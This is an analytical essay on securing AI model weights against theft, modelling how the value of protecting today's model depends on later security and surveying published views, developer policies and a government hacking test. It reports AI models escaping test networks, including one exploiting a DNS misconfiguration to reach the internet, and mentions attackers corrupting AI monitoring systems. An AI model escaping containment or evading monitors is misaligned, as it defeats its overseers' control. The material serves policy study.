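| 26 | 46 | 40 | 6 months |
| 32 | 52 | 40 | 12 months |
| 38 or later, or never | 58 | 40 | 18 months |

A rival that stole today's model builds its own equivalent of the next one by month 20, and after that has no need to steal the next one. A rival that failed to steal today's model would not build that equivalent until month 38. Protecting today's model therefore delays the rival in matching the next model only if the next model is still safe after month 20, which is 16 months after the leader finished training it. The protection has its full value only if the next model stays safe until month 38.

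A shorter delay is still valuable. Each month the developer delays the second theft, up to month 20, delays the rival's finish by a month. But that benefit comes from protecting the next model, and the developer gets it whether or not today's model is stolen.

The security that protects later models therefore has to be in place early. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to raise weight security from level 3 to level 5, even with AI systems that are superhuman at cybersecurity. If the leader in the worked example started such a programme in month 0, it would finish in month 12, but it would train the next model in month 4 and the final one in month 8. Unless it paused, it would need some intermediate protection for both.

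In Dean's forecast, the leading American developer takes such an intermediate step. China steals the company's most advanced model in early 2027, which prompts it to move to level 4, and then to level 5 towards the end of the year. If the intermediate step prevents further thefts, the outcome resembles the 40-month row of the first table, because one model is lost but its successors are safe. Protecting the first model would then have had its full permanent-security value, provided the developer would have tightened security just as quickly without the theft.

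The leader gains the full 18 months from today's model only if it keeps the weights safe for that whole time, long after the model has stopped being its best. Dean counts a developer as having reached a given security level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching attacker to steal the weights in under two months. Nine such attempts fit into 18 months. If they were independent, the chance of defeating all nine would be 0.95⁹, or about 63%.

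A later theft of today's model does less damage, however. If the rival steals it in month 12, it finishes in month 52, only six months sooner than without any theft. So it makes more sense for the developer to relax security on a model gradually, as rivals approach the same ability by themselves, than to do so on the day a newer model replaces it.

### How much lead is enough?

Counting months treats each one as equally valuable, which may be quite wrong for a leader that wants the time for safety work. Suppose the leader needs a fixed amount of extra time to make the final model safe, and will take it only if it can still finish before the rival. According to the first table, the leader has 50 months to spare if nothing is stolen, 32 if only today's model is stolen, and 16 if the next one is stolen.

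If the safety work takes a year, the leader has enough time in every row, and neither protection affects the result. If it takes two years, the leader needs to protect the next model, but protecting today's makes no difference. The leader needs to protect today's model only if the work takes between 32 and 50 months, and then it needs to protect the next model too. For a 40-month project, protecting today's model would give the leader enough time only if later security were also good.

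These cut-offs are much too sharp to be realistic, because nobody knows how long the safety work would take and a little extra time would presumably help a little. For a leader that was very uncertain about how much time it needed, counting months would again be roughly right. Still, the figure of 18 can mislead even when later security is perfect. For example, a leader that needs only two years has more than enough time in either case.

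The example also assumes that the rival's finishing date still matters after month 8. By then the leader has a superintelligent model and might use it to protect itself, negotiate, or stop the rival altogether. If it did so quickly, it might not matter whether the rival would have finished in month 24 or month 58. But if the leader chose to go slowly, as the commenter hoped, that date could determine how slowly it was willing to go.

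### What the thief can do in the meantime

The calculation that gave zero considers only when the rival finishes, so it omits what the rival does with the stolen model before then. If the leader protects today's model and loses the next one in month 4, its final lead is the same as if the rival had stolen both, but it has still benefited by keeping the rival from using a powerful model for four months.

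This benefit also depends on later security, though less strongly. If later models stay safe, protecting today's model denies the rival that level of ability for 18 months. If the next theft succeeds in month 4, the denial lasts only 4 months. When q is 80%, the expected denial is 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.8 months, compared with an expected final lead of 3.6 months. So while a permanent-security estimate can be too high, a default-security estimate can be too low if it counts only the final lead.

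Keeping a model from a thief for four months could save many lives if the thief would have used it for attacks during that time. Suppose, for illustration, that each month of access carries an independent 1% chance of a catastrophic attack. Four months without access would avoid a risk of about 4%, and 18 months would avoid about 16.5%. The risk would still begin after the next theft, perhaps at a higher rate because the next model is better, but defenders would have had four more months to fix software or stockpile medicines.

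A rival could use today's model for AI research during the four months before the next theft, and some of the methods it developed would still be useful after it stole the better model. The example leaves out this benefit. If all four months of progress carried over, the rival would finish in month 20 instead of month 24, so protecting today's model would delay the rival by four months even though the next theft succeeded. The true delay is probably shorter, since the rival might use the next model to rediscover the same methods within days.

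The rival would also need computing power for this interim use. With only a fifth of the leader's chips, it would have to divert some from training to run the stolen model on other work. If the computing power needed to run models grows as it does in Ord's example, the rival would have to give up more training for the same amount of use.

### When one leak is enough

For some kinds of misuse, such as those Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris, the risk depends on whether a dangerous model is ever stolen, because the thief does not need to keep up with anyone.

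Let W be 1 if no dangerous model ever leaks and 0 otherwise, and suppose that today's model is already dangerous. Then W(1,1) is 1 and the other three outcomes are 0, so the interaction is again positive, at its highest possible value of 1. Protecting today's model raises W from 0 to 1 if later models are safe, but only delays the first leak if one of them gets out. If q is 80%, protecting today's model raises the chance that no dangerous model ever leaks from zero to 20%.

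In the race, protecting the next model was worth 16 months even to a leader that had lost today's. When one leak is enough, protecting the next model after a theft is worth nothing, because the thief already has what it needs. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered. Those models were not dangerous enough for this to matter much, but if the next one to leak is dangerous enough, better security afterwards will not get it back.

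This gives a developer a reason to protect a dangerous model now even if it is pessimistic about later security. Suppose it thinks later security has only a 20% chance of being good enough. If it leaves today's model unprotected for that reason, it loses that 20% chance of preventing misuse. Whether the chance justifies the cost of protection depends on how bad the misuse would be. A 20% chance of preventing a biological weapon could be worth a lot, but protecting a model that can't do much harm would be worth little, however good later security turned out to be.

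The value of q also depends on the attacker, because a developer's later security might reliably stop criminals but still fail against a major intelligence service. If q were 80% for the intelligence service and 10% for a criminal group, and a second theft would fully make up for a failed first one, today's protection would keep 20% of its permanent-security value against the service and 90% against the criminals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

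*Implications of the AI Security Gap* gives another reason to defend against weaker attackers. The states with the best hackers don't want terrorists to have powerful AI, so they might steal a model, use it themselves and try to keep it from spreading. A developer that can't stop such a state can still limit how many others get the model. This argument depends on the state having better security than the developer, or at least on nobody stealing the model again. But if it is even partly right, an estimate based on a single rival will undervalue protection against everyone else.

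### When practice helps with the next theft

In all of these cases the interaction is zero or positive, so today's protection is worth at least as much with good later security as with bad. The interaction can also be negative. If a thief learns something from today's model that helps it exploit the next one, today's protection matters more when the next model is also stolen.

The worked example left out adaptation time. Suppose the rival needs six months to get its first stolen model working properly, and that everything it learns applies to later ones. If later models are protected from theft and the rival steals today's, it finishes in month 46 instead of 40. Protecting today's model is then worth 12 months instead of 18, because stealing it saves the rival less time.

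Now suppose the rival steals the next model in month 4. If it has never had one of the leader's models before, it needs until month 10 to get this one working and finishes in month 30. If it also stole today's model in month 0, it has had four months of practice, so it gets the next model working in month 6 and finishes in month 26. Protecting today's model is now worth a four-month delay, where before it was worth nothing.

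| Time to adapt the first stolen model | Worth of protection now if later models are safe | Worth if the rival steals the next model | Expected worth at q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 0 months | 3.6 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 4 months | 5.6 months |
| 15 months | 3 months | 4 months | 3.8 months |

With six months of adaptation, the interaction shrinks from 18 to 8 because the permanent-security estimate falls and the default-security estimate rises. With 15 months, the interaction is −1, which means protecting today's model is worth slightly more when later security is weak.

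Adaptation has to take this long to reverse the sign because the leader in this example moves so fast. The rival can get at most four months of practice before the next model replaces the one it is practising on. If the leader took ten months over each generation and adaptation also took ten, the first theft would give the rival ten months of practice. The rival would still need 18 months to match today's model unaided. Protecting today's model would then be worth 8 months if later models were safe and 10 months if the rival stole the next one.

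Fifteen months is probably too long for a capable state, which could start practising on open-weight models without stealing anything. It would then learn less from the first theft, so preventing that theft would be less valuable. The leader's models would teach a thief much that open-weight models could not only if they were unusual in some way, such as in the chips or software they need.

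## What do published arguments assume about later security?

People who write about weight security rarely give a figure for the chance that a thief also gets the next model, but a reader can usually infer roughly what they expect from their recommendations. Five well-developed arguments from 2024 and 2025 share the premise that AI companies' security is too weak to stop the best state hackers. They differ on how good it could become and on which thefts would matter by then.

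### Weak models now, strong models later

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe for making it would not do much for China. He worried about the theft, some years later, of a model that could do AI research by itself. He argued that China could immediately use such a model to develop its successors, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, but a lead of one or two months would leave none.

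Lohn's view of GPT-4 doesn't depend on whether later models are stolen. Even if every later American model had stayed secure, a stolen GPT-4 would have lost its value fairly soon. By January 2026 anyone could download Kimi K2.5, which scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. But his argument was specific to GPT-4 and doesn't apply to the models of 2026. In April he already thought China had reason to steal Mythos for its hacking ability.

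Aschenbrenner was pessimistic about the default outlook for future weights. He cited a security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if it made that its first priority. Getting the chance of theft below 10% would require something like a government project and years of preparation. He advised starting at once. That advice would still hold if a few models were stolen in the meantime, because protecting a strong model is valuable even when a rival already has its predecessor. It fails only if the security programme finishes too late or doesn't work.

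He considered protecting algorithmic secrets more urgent. He expected the methods then under development to be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. Without better security, he predicted, the most important ones would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold.

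Aschenbrenner's argument for keeping training methods secret depends on later weight security more than it seems to. Suppose a rival has a fifth of the leader's computing power and lacks methods that make training ten times as efficient. It trains models as if it had a fiftieth of the leader's computing power, and stealing the methods would bring it back to a fifth. But if it can steal the finished weights, it can run the leader's model without knowing how the leader made it. The methods would then matter only when the rival trains its own model, which it would seldom need to do if it could steal every new generation. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both the methods and the weights, so his position is consistent. Someone who expects the weights to leak anyway should worry less than he did about the methods.

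*Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (Brundage, March 2025) offers some evidence on how long such secrets last. It points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek used an approach similar to one that OpenAI had demonstrated a few months earlier. Both companies used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to get longer and more useful reasoning. This was the kind of breakthrough Aschenbrenner had in mind. DeepSeek may have found the method for itself once OpenAI had shown that it worked. If rivals can generally do that, even perfect secrecy would delay them by months rather than the years Aschenbrenner hoped for.

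Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, also disagreed with him about what a company can realistically keep secret. Brundage suspected that protecting a large fraction of a company's methods would cost too much because methods are so easy to pass on. RAND's 2026 work on algorithmic secrets supports his view that they are hard to protect, since they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

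Aschenbrenner answered that probably only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, and that quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour. But those firms mainly have to keep out competitors, while Aschenbrenner himself expected China to commit billions of dollars and thousands of people to stealing from AI companies.

### Measuring against perfect security

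Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, read AI companies' published safety policies in 2025 and found that they planned only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI. He expected this to add a lot of existential risk compared with perfect security, because a developer can't prioritize safety without losing the race if a rival can immediately steal an AI that greatly speeds up research. He had in mind an AI as useful to a company as making its employees work ten times faster. That would speed up overall progress only about threefold, since progress depends even more on computing power.

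Stein-Perlman compares two whole futures. In the worked example, his comparison corresponds to the 34-month difference between losing both models and losing neither, which is the wrong figure for deciding whether to protect one of them. He didn't use the comparison to make that decision. He thought that strong security was not yet necessary and that most of the benefit would come only at SL5. He wanted companies to work on SL5 readiness because he had heard from security specialists that getting to SL5 would probably take at least a couple of years.

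A company that acted on only the first half of his argument could easily waste money. For example, it might spend heavily to move its current model from SL3 to SL4, which is still well short of the level at which he expected most of the benefit, and then let the protection lapse with the next release. A state that had failed to steal the first model could then steal the new one. His estimate of the risk supports a programme that lasts through several generations of models much more than it supports a single upgrade.

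He also explained why such a programme was unlikely. SL5 would slow a company's development, and the company has no good way of proving its security level to competitors, who will suspect it of cutting corners. Assuming perfect security therefore helps to estimate what developers could gain by acting together, but is a poor way to predict what any of them will do alone.

He judged OpenAI's "High" standard to be about SL2 or slightly better. Google DeepMind recommended something like SL4 only for AI that had taken over almost all of the research, and Anthropic promised a future standard that would stop state-level thieves. He warned that the companies would probably abandon even the plans he criticised. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which safeguards its models need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally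 committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, explained why in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that, within two years, the company would reach the capabilities for which the old policy implied protection from states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so much that the effect would be similar. So the SL3 to SL4 path that Stein-Perlman called very inadequate may have been optimistic, at least at its upper end.

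*AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) also assumes perfect security without saying so. It cites the years of advantage that a theft could wipe out as a reason to build hardware that enforces protections on weights. As with the 34 months, those years fairly measure the benefit only if the hardware will protect later models too.

### Expecting thieves to get the early models

In early 2025, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt explicitly forecast later security in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*. He expected security to improve as models became more powerful, with AI doing some of the security work, and he expected attackers to try harder as they realised what was at stake. The first two columns below give his forecast, which assumes powerful AI arrives soon. The percentages are invented to illustrate what the forecast implies.

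| Model | Greenblatt's forecast | Illustrative chance of theft | Chance that ten points more protection changes the best model the rival has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up the human side of AI research tenfold | Perhaps SL3 at most; easy to steal for a state that wants it | 90% | 2.4% |
| Outperforms top human experts | Perhaps SL4 at most; a rival probably steals it | 70% | 8% |
| Far beyond human ability | Good enough to prevent theft | 20% | 10% |

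The last column assumes that the thefts are independent and that the rival uses the best model it can get. Protecting the first model matters only if the rival steals neither of the other two, which happens 24% of the time (0.3 × 0.8). Cutting the chance of the first theft by ten percentage points therefore changes the outcome in 2.4% of cases. The same cut for the second model changes the outcome in 8% of cases, because it matters whenever the rival fails to steal the third, which happens 80% of the time.

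Because of this forecast, Greenblatt thought computing power, adaptation time and use would decide the balance between the United States and China. He expected the United States to steal from China if China were ahead. DeepSeek's strong results didn't change his view much, because he already expected China to steal models that good. He concluded that export controls were particularly important and had to cover chips for running models as well as for training them.

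This conclusion would not hold if security were permanent. If neither country could ever steal the other's model weights, the quality of China's own developers would matter a great deal, and DeepSeek's success would have been important news about the American lead.

Although he expected thieves to succeed, Greenblatt thought that marginal improvements in security were important. The two views are consistent because he expected the last model to be safe. A rival that can't steal the last model has to build on something weaker, so it matters which of the earlier ones it has. If the chance of losing the last model were 90% instead of 20%, the 8% in the table would fall to 1%. His case for protecting the second model therefore depends on the third staying secure, and he admitted that attackers might make an unprecedented effort to steal it.

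Greenblatt later wrote a rough roadmap with a colleague to accompany AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario of how things could go well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the scenario a wish list. The roadmap, which another writer summarised in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, is for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. Surprisingly, if weights and methods leak, and China's progress comes mostly from those leaks, then slowing down early is "basically free" for the leader, because China slows down too.

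Suppose the rival always steals the leader's newest model one month after the leader finishes it. The rival then ends up a month behind whether the leader takes four months or a year to train the next one. The leader can therefore slow down without losing its lead, as long as it finishes before the rival could build the next model by itself. In the worked example, the rival would need 20 months to do that from a stolen copy of the current model, so the leader could take well over a year without being overtaken. The other American companies would have to slow down as well, or one of them would take the lead.

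Weak security therefore reduces both the value of protecting today's model and how much the leader loses by being cautious. With good security, the leader would have more time for safety work, but each month of delay would take a month off its real lead.

### How many thieves get the model

Dan Braun of Apollo Research thought in 2025 that AI companies were at least several years away from even a minimal version of SL5. He still considered it "robustly good" to reduce the number of adversaries who could steal a model, provided it matters how many groups have the model and who they are. Some of the weaker attackers might spread the model more widely than a state would. Banerjee suggests that hackers who believe strongly in open software might publish stolen weights on principle. He thinks states probably would not, because revealing the theft would hurt them diplomatically.

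Braun's argument also helps to explain why a dispute in May 2025 mattered. Anthropic had changed ASL-3, the security standard it was about to adopt, to exclude theft by employees with any access to systems that process the weights. Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard about a week before announcing that it had met it. Anthropic called the change minor. Stein-Perlman replied that the exception probably covered many employees, and that many outsiders can hack an employee and use that person's access. Neither Greenblatt nor Stein-Perlman thought the old standard would have stopped China, but if Stein-Perlman is right, the change could have let in many weaker attackers.

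Braun has to assume that those attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere. He was not confident of this, because he expected that if powerful AI came soon, other groups would catch up within a year, probably helped by theft. He thought that only strong intervention by the American government could then stop the technology from spreading, and that catastrophe was likely without it.

The security of other developers therefore matters to Braun's argument much as later security does. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance per year of losing its weights to criminals. If the risks are independent, the chance that criminals get at least one model in a given year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If one developer makes its model perfectly secure, the chance falls only to about 34%. If it were the only developer, the same effort would cut the chance from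 10% to zero.

Fewer thieves is always better, as Braun argued, but sometimes only slightly. He also expected strict security to slow research a lot, perhaps safety research most of all. Much of that work involves testing the newest models in many ways, which is hard when few people have access and each experiment needs approval. Researchers who study a model's inner workings might not be allowed to take their data out of the secure system, in case it revealed too much about the weights. Measures that keep out criminals with little disruption seem worthwhile under almost any forecast of later security, but measures that slow everyone down seem worthwhile only under a more optimistic one.

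Braun gave preventing sabotage as another reason to keep attackers out. Even at SL5, a developer has to let in large amounts of training data, which an enemy could tamper with. For example, an attacker might corrupt the system that monitors a powerful AI for bad behaviour. He thought that once security was reasonably good, sabotage would be so much easier than theft that it should be the bigger concern. If an intruder could do serious harm by sabotaging today's model, keeping the intruder out is valuable even if somebody steals the next one.

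### Can a developer keep states out at all?

Brundage wrote his post against what he called "security doomers", who think companies can't protect AI from sophisticated states, or could do so only by slowing research too much. He agreed that companies were improving security too slowly to stop such states from stealing the extremely powerful systems he expected very soon, and that no company would accept a measure that halved its research speed. His default forecast was therefore close to Greenblatt's, but he was optimistic about what companies and governments could achieve if they shared the work.

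He thought weights were the right thing to protect because hardly anyone needs direct access to them. Customers and most of a developer's own researchers need only the model's answers, so a data centre could let questions in and answers out while making it very hard to remove the weights. He compared weights to the most important private keys in internet cryptography, which organisations routinely keep safe although billions of people depend on them. He also compared weights to nuclear weapons, which must be ready for use but well protected from thieves.

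Both comparisons show that institutions can guard something valuable when they try hard enough. But weights are harder to lock away than a key, which can stay in a vault, because a popular model's weights have to be on every machine that serves it. Aschenbrenner warned that these machines would probably outnumber those used for training and be much less protected. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence of what it would cost to guard a model in constant use.

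Brundage's test of success was that stealing a model should cost much more than recreating it. That standard rises as models get more expensive. Security that forces a thief to spend $300 million passes the test for a model that would cost $100 million to recreate, but fails for one that would cost $2 billion. Brundage noted that Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost about $1 billion, and he expected training runs to overtake that figure soon. A state that badly wants a model a year earlier might also pay more to steal it than to build one.

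Brundage's argument doesn't depend on how secure the next model will be. He said that there will always be *some* weights worth protecting, whether or not today's are among them, so it makes sense to develop the technology. He gave priority to two shared investments. One was confidential computing, which uses features of the chips to protect data while they process it but was not yet ready for full-sized models. The other was freely available designs for letting staff use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. This work could still be useful even if thieves took both the current model and the next one. It would be wasted only if it didn't carry over to later models, or if states could always get around it.

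Karnofsky's 2026 account is the most serious challenge, because he had urged companies to protect their weights and then watched one company try to do it. He still called weight security extremely important, but was no longer sure that it should come before other security work. He worried that Anthropic's work on limiting how fast data can leave its systems had drawn effort away from dull improvements that help against many kinds of attack. The goal of stopping states from stealing weights had also failed to create urgency. The only options seemed to be long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements that would not be enough.

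Karnofsky works for a company that would have to pay for stricter security, and he was defending a policy with weaker commitments, so it is reasonable to give his view somewhat less weight. He also has inside knowledge of how hard the problem is. Dean estimates that a government programme could reach SL5 in about a year, but he assumes AI systems that are superhuman at cybersecurity, so his estimate is not a direct rebuttal of Karnofsky.

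Karnofsky and Brundage could both be right. Karnofsky was talking about one company over about two years, without a pause. Brundage set no deadline and counted on help from governments and other companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years, which fits both views. Security that can stop state attackers may well be possible but still arrive too late for the first models that can do AI research by themselves. In that case, starting now would mainly benefit later models.

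The table gives each author's view of later security and what it implies for spending today. The last column is partly inference, since not every author discusses budgets.

| Author | Assumed later security | What follows for spending on protection now |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Too weak against China without a government project | Little on GPT-4's weights; a lot on algorithmic secrets and on preparing to protect future weights |
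| Stein-Perlman, 2025 | SL3 to SL4 planned, measured against perfect security | Work towards SL5 readiness and coordination; little reason for a one-off upgrade |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Weak for early models, good for very superhuman ones | Improve security before the last models that a rival could otherwise steal |
| Braun, 2025 | Too weak against the best state hackers for several years | Keep out weaker attackers, especially where this is cheap |
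| Brundage, 2025 | Weak by default, but good for the most important weights if companies and governments share the work | Fund technology that will protect many models |
| Karnofsky, 2026 | Not state-proof within about two years without a pause | Favour general improvements over a rush to stop states |

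## How well protected will future models be by default?

Most of those forecasts date from 2024 and 2025. Since then, the leading developers have rewritten their security plans, some of their models have broken out of test networks, and AI has made skilled hacking much cheaper. This evidence helps narrow the plausible range for *q*, the chance that a thief gets the next model anyway.

A default forecast includes the improvements that developers will make without any further push. For example, Anthropic has announced a large security upgrade for 2027. If it would finish that upgrade anyway, the upgrade belongs in the forecast, and also counting it as a benefit of some new effort would count it twice.

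### What developers have committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most on protection from states.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its current ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
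| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new types | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate AI research | Research projects on extreme security, and close monitoring of its own AI development | Roughly SL4, with protection from top states and from insiders, including the chief executive |

Nothing in the middle column commits Anthropic to a higher level of weight security than ASL-3. In its 2025 form, that standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, or many insiders. Anthropic left the insiders out partly because it thought a biological catastrophe would most likely involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they would more probably get one by jailbreaking a model than by stealing it. Its other reason was that, for models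 that do AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself. Neither reason covers a rival state that steals a model to speed up its own research, which is the case where *q* matters most.

Even the SL4 recommendation may be one level too low. A state would likely use one of its few top-priority operations to steal a model that can automate AI research, and only SL5 is meant to withstand those operations.

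The trigger for the last row also comes late. Anthropic will consider it met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In July the company clarified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. A model could therefore be very useful to a thief's research programme for some time before it met the definition.

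Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant. If all of its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will match those measures. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor has weak security. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but the current race among several companies looks more like the one its promises don't cover.

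OpenAI's plans are harder to determine. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model with a dangerous capability rated "High", and during development too if the rating is "Critical". The 2025 version set a security standard for High but deferred the one for Critical. The company can also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it would have to first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the competitor.

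On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level, because of its hacking ability. The company said its safeguards had to cover two dangers, people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions by itself. It did not list theft of the weights, though a thief could get around the safeguards against both. OpenAI may well have tightened its weight security without saying so, but the announcement is poor evidence that reaching Critical automatically brings protection against states.

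OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, has more on protecting the weights. OpenAI encrypts them, requires several people to approve access, keeps detailed logs, screens its staff and hires outsiders to attack its systems. These measures are sensible, but the security section doesn't specify which attackers they should stop, so nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI would consider a break-in by a state a failure. The plans may change again, since OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its main framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

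In 2025, Google DeepMind proposed security levels of up to about SL4 as recommendations for the whole industry. It said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

So all three companies have left themselves room to protect their models less if a competitor does. Each has a reasonable argument for this, because one careful company can't stop an equally good model from being stolen from a rival. But if every company reasons that way, they could all end up only as secure as the least secure of them.

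### What the law adds

Governments have started to turn some of these voluntary plans into law. GovAI traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to the companies' own frameworks. California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

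The rules still make it harder to weaken a plan quietly. OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year and has promised to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It also has to report certain serious safety incidents. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) went further by defining any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Such a rule would do little to prevent theft, but it would help outsiders estimate *q* if developers noticed the thefts.

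### What is known about their actual security

The Financial Times's December assessment that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3 is the most direct public evidence of current security, but outsiders can't easily check it. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asked OpenAI for transparent audits, or at least the results of simulated break-ins, and complained that the company had declined to share past security incidents. OpenAI's outside certifications don't show that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service, because they mostly show that a company has sound procedures.

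The biggest security goal in Anthropic's roadmap is a broad upgrade of its internal systems. The company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of improvements by July 1, 2027. It also says in the roadmap that its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, Anthropic could have such a model for several months before it finishes the upgrade. It expects to have met most of its goals by early 2027, but does not list the upgrade among its examples.

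Anthropic has also explored much stronger protection. Its *Previous goals* archive describes a project to simulate the company's work under extreme security, including networks with no ordinary outside connection. In May the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive, and it postponed the project to concentrate on the broad upgrade. By October it had built prototypes, begun using some of the controls, and planned to run models for users in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had spent little effort on the matching physical security. This is more progress than its scepticism in May suggested, though a prototype is still far from a whole company working under SL5.

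The breaches that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 are relevant even though they involved models getting out of a network that was supposed to contain them, rather than attackers getting in. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and rebuilt its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models with no live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has its strongest models continually try to escape.

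On September 20, an OpenAI model in training exploited a mistake in the set-up of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

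Eighteen minutes could be fast enough to interrupt a weight theft. Copying 1.56 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3's weight file, would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. At ten gigabits per second it would take 21 minutes, leaving the reviewer almost no time to act. Limiting how fast data can leave therefore makes quick detection much more useful. But a human spy would probably try harder than this model did to disguise the copying as ordinary traffic, and might spread it over weeks.

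These incidents are mixed evidence about how well future models will be protected. A simple configuration error defeated a network that OpenAI had rebuilt only weeks earlier, which suggests that a patient outsider could find errors too. But OpenAI also stopped valuable work twice in three months to fix its security. Brundage and Karnofsky both doubted that companies would accept large delays for security. These pauses were short, but they show that a company will accept some delay. Developers may also improve weight security partly because they are afraid of their own models, since isolated networks and constant monitoring make weights harder to steal too.

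### How AI changes the attack

On December 1, 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which reports the results of the institute's hardest hacking test so far. The institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Its earlier tests had contained a planted way in, but this one had none, so the models had to find weaknesses that the designers didn't know about.

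Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate systems for offices, administrators and researchers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. SpecterOps, a security firm, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Each model started on one computer with access to the network but no login details. It had to take control of the Windows machines in the research section by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password.

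| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two successful models did original security research during their runs, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. The institute had spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

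Several things made the test easier than a real theft. Automated software protected the machines, but there were no human or AI defenders to notice an intruder and respond. The institute had turned off the models' refusals to help with hacking. It had also turned off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, including one that guards login secrets. And a mistake in the router's settings let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without breaking into the outer ones. The institute said the models in effect started from "a position of assumed compromise" (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

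The result is therefore strong evidence about what these models can do once they have a foothold, but weak evidence about whether they could get one. Repeating the test doesn't help much with this, because all twelve runs were on the same network, with the same mistake in it. Twelve successes out of twelve would be surprising if the true success rate on that network were below about 78%, but the rate could be different on a network without the mistake. The institute plans to fix the mistake and test models from both inside and outside the network.

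The target also differed from a developer's systems, where the weights are mostly on large computing clusters, often behind a rule that several people must approve access. Someone with an administrator's password would still need to copy terabytes of data without anyone noticing. The NCSC warned that the test does not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It added that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

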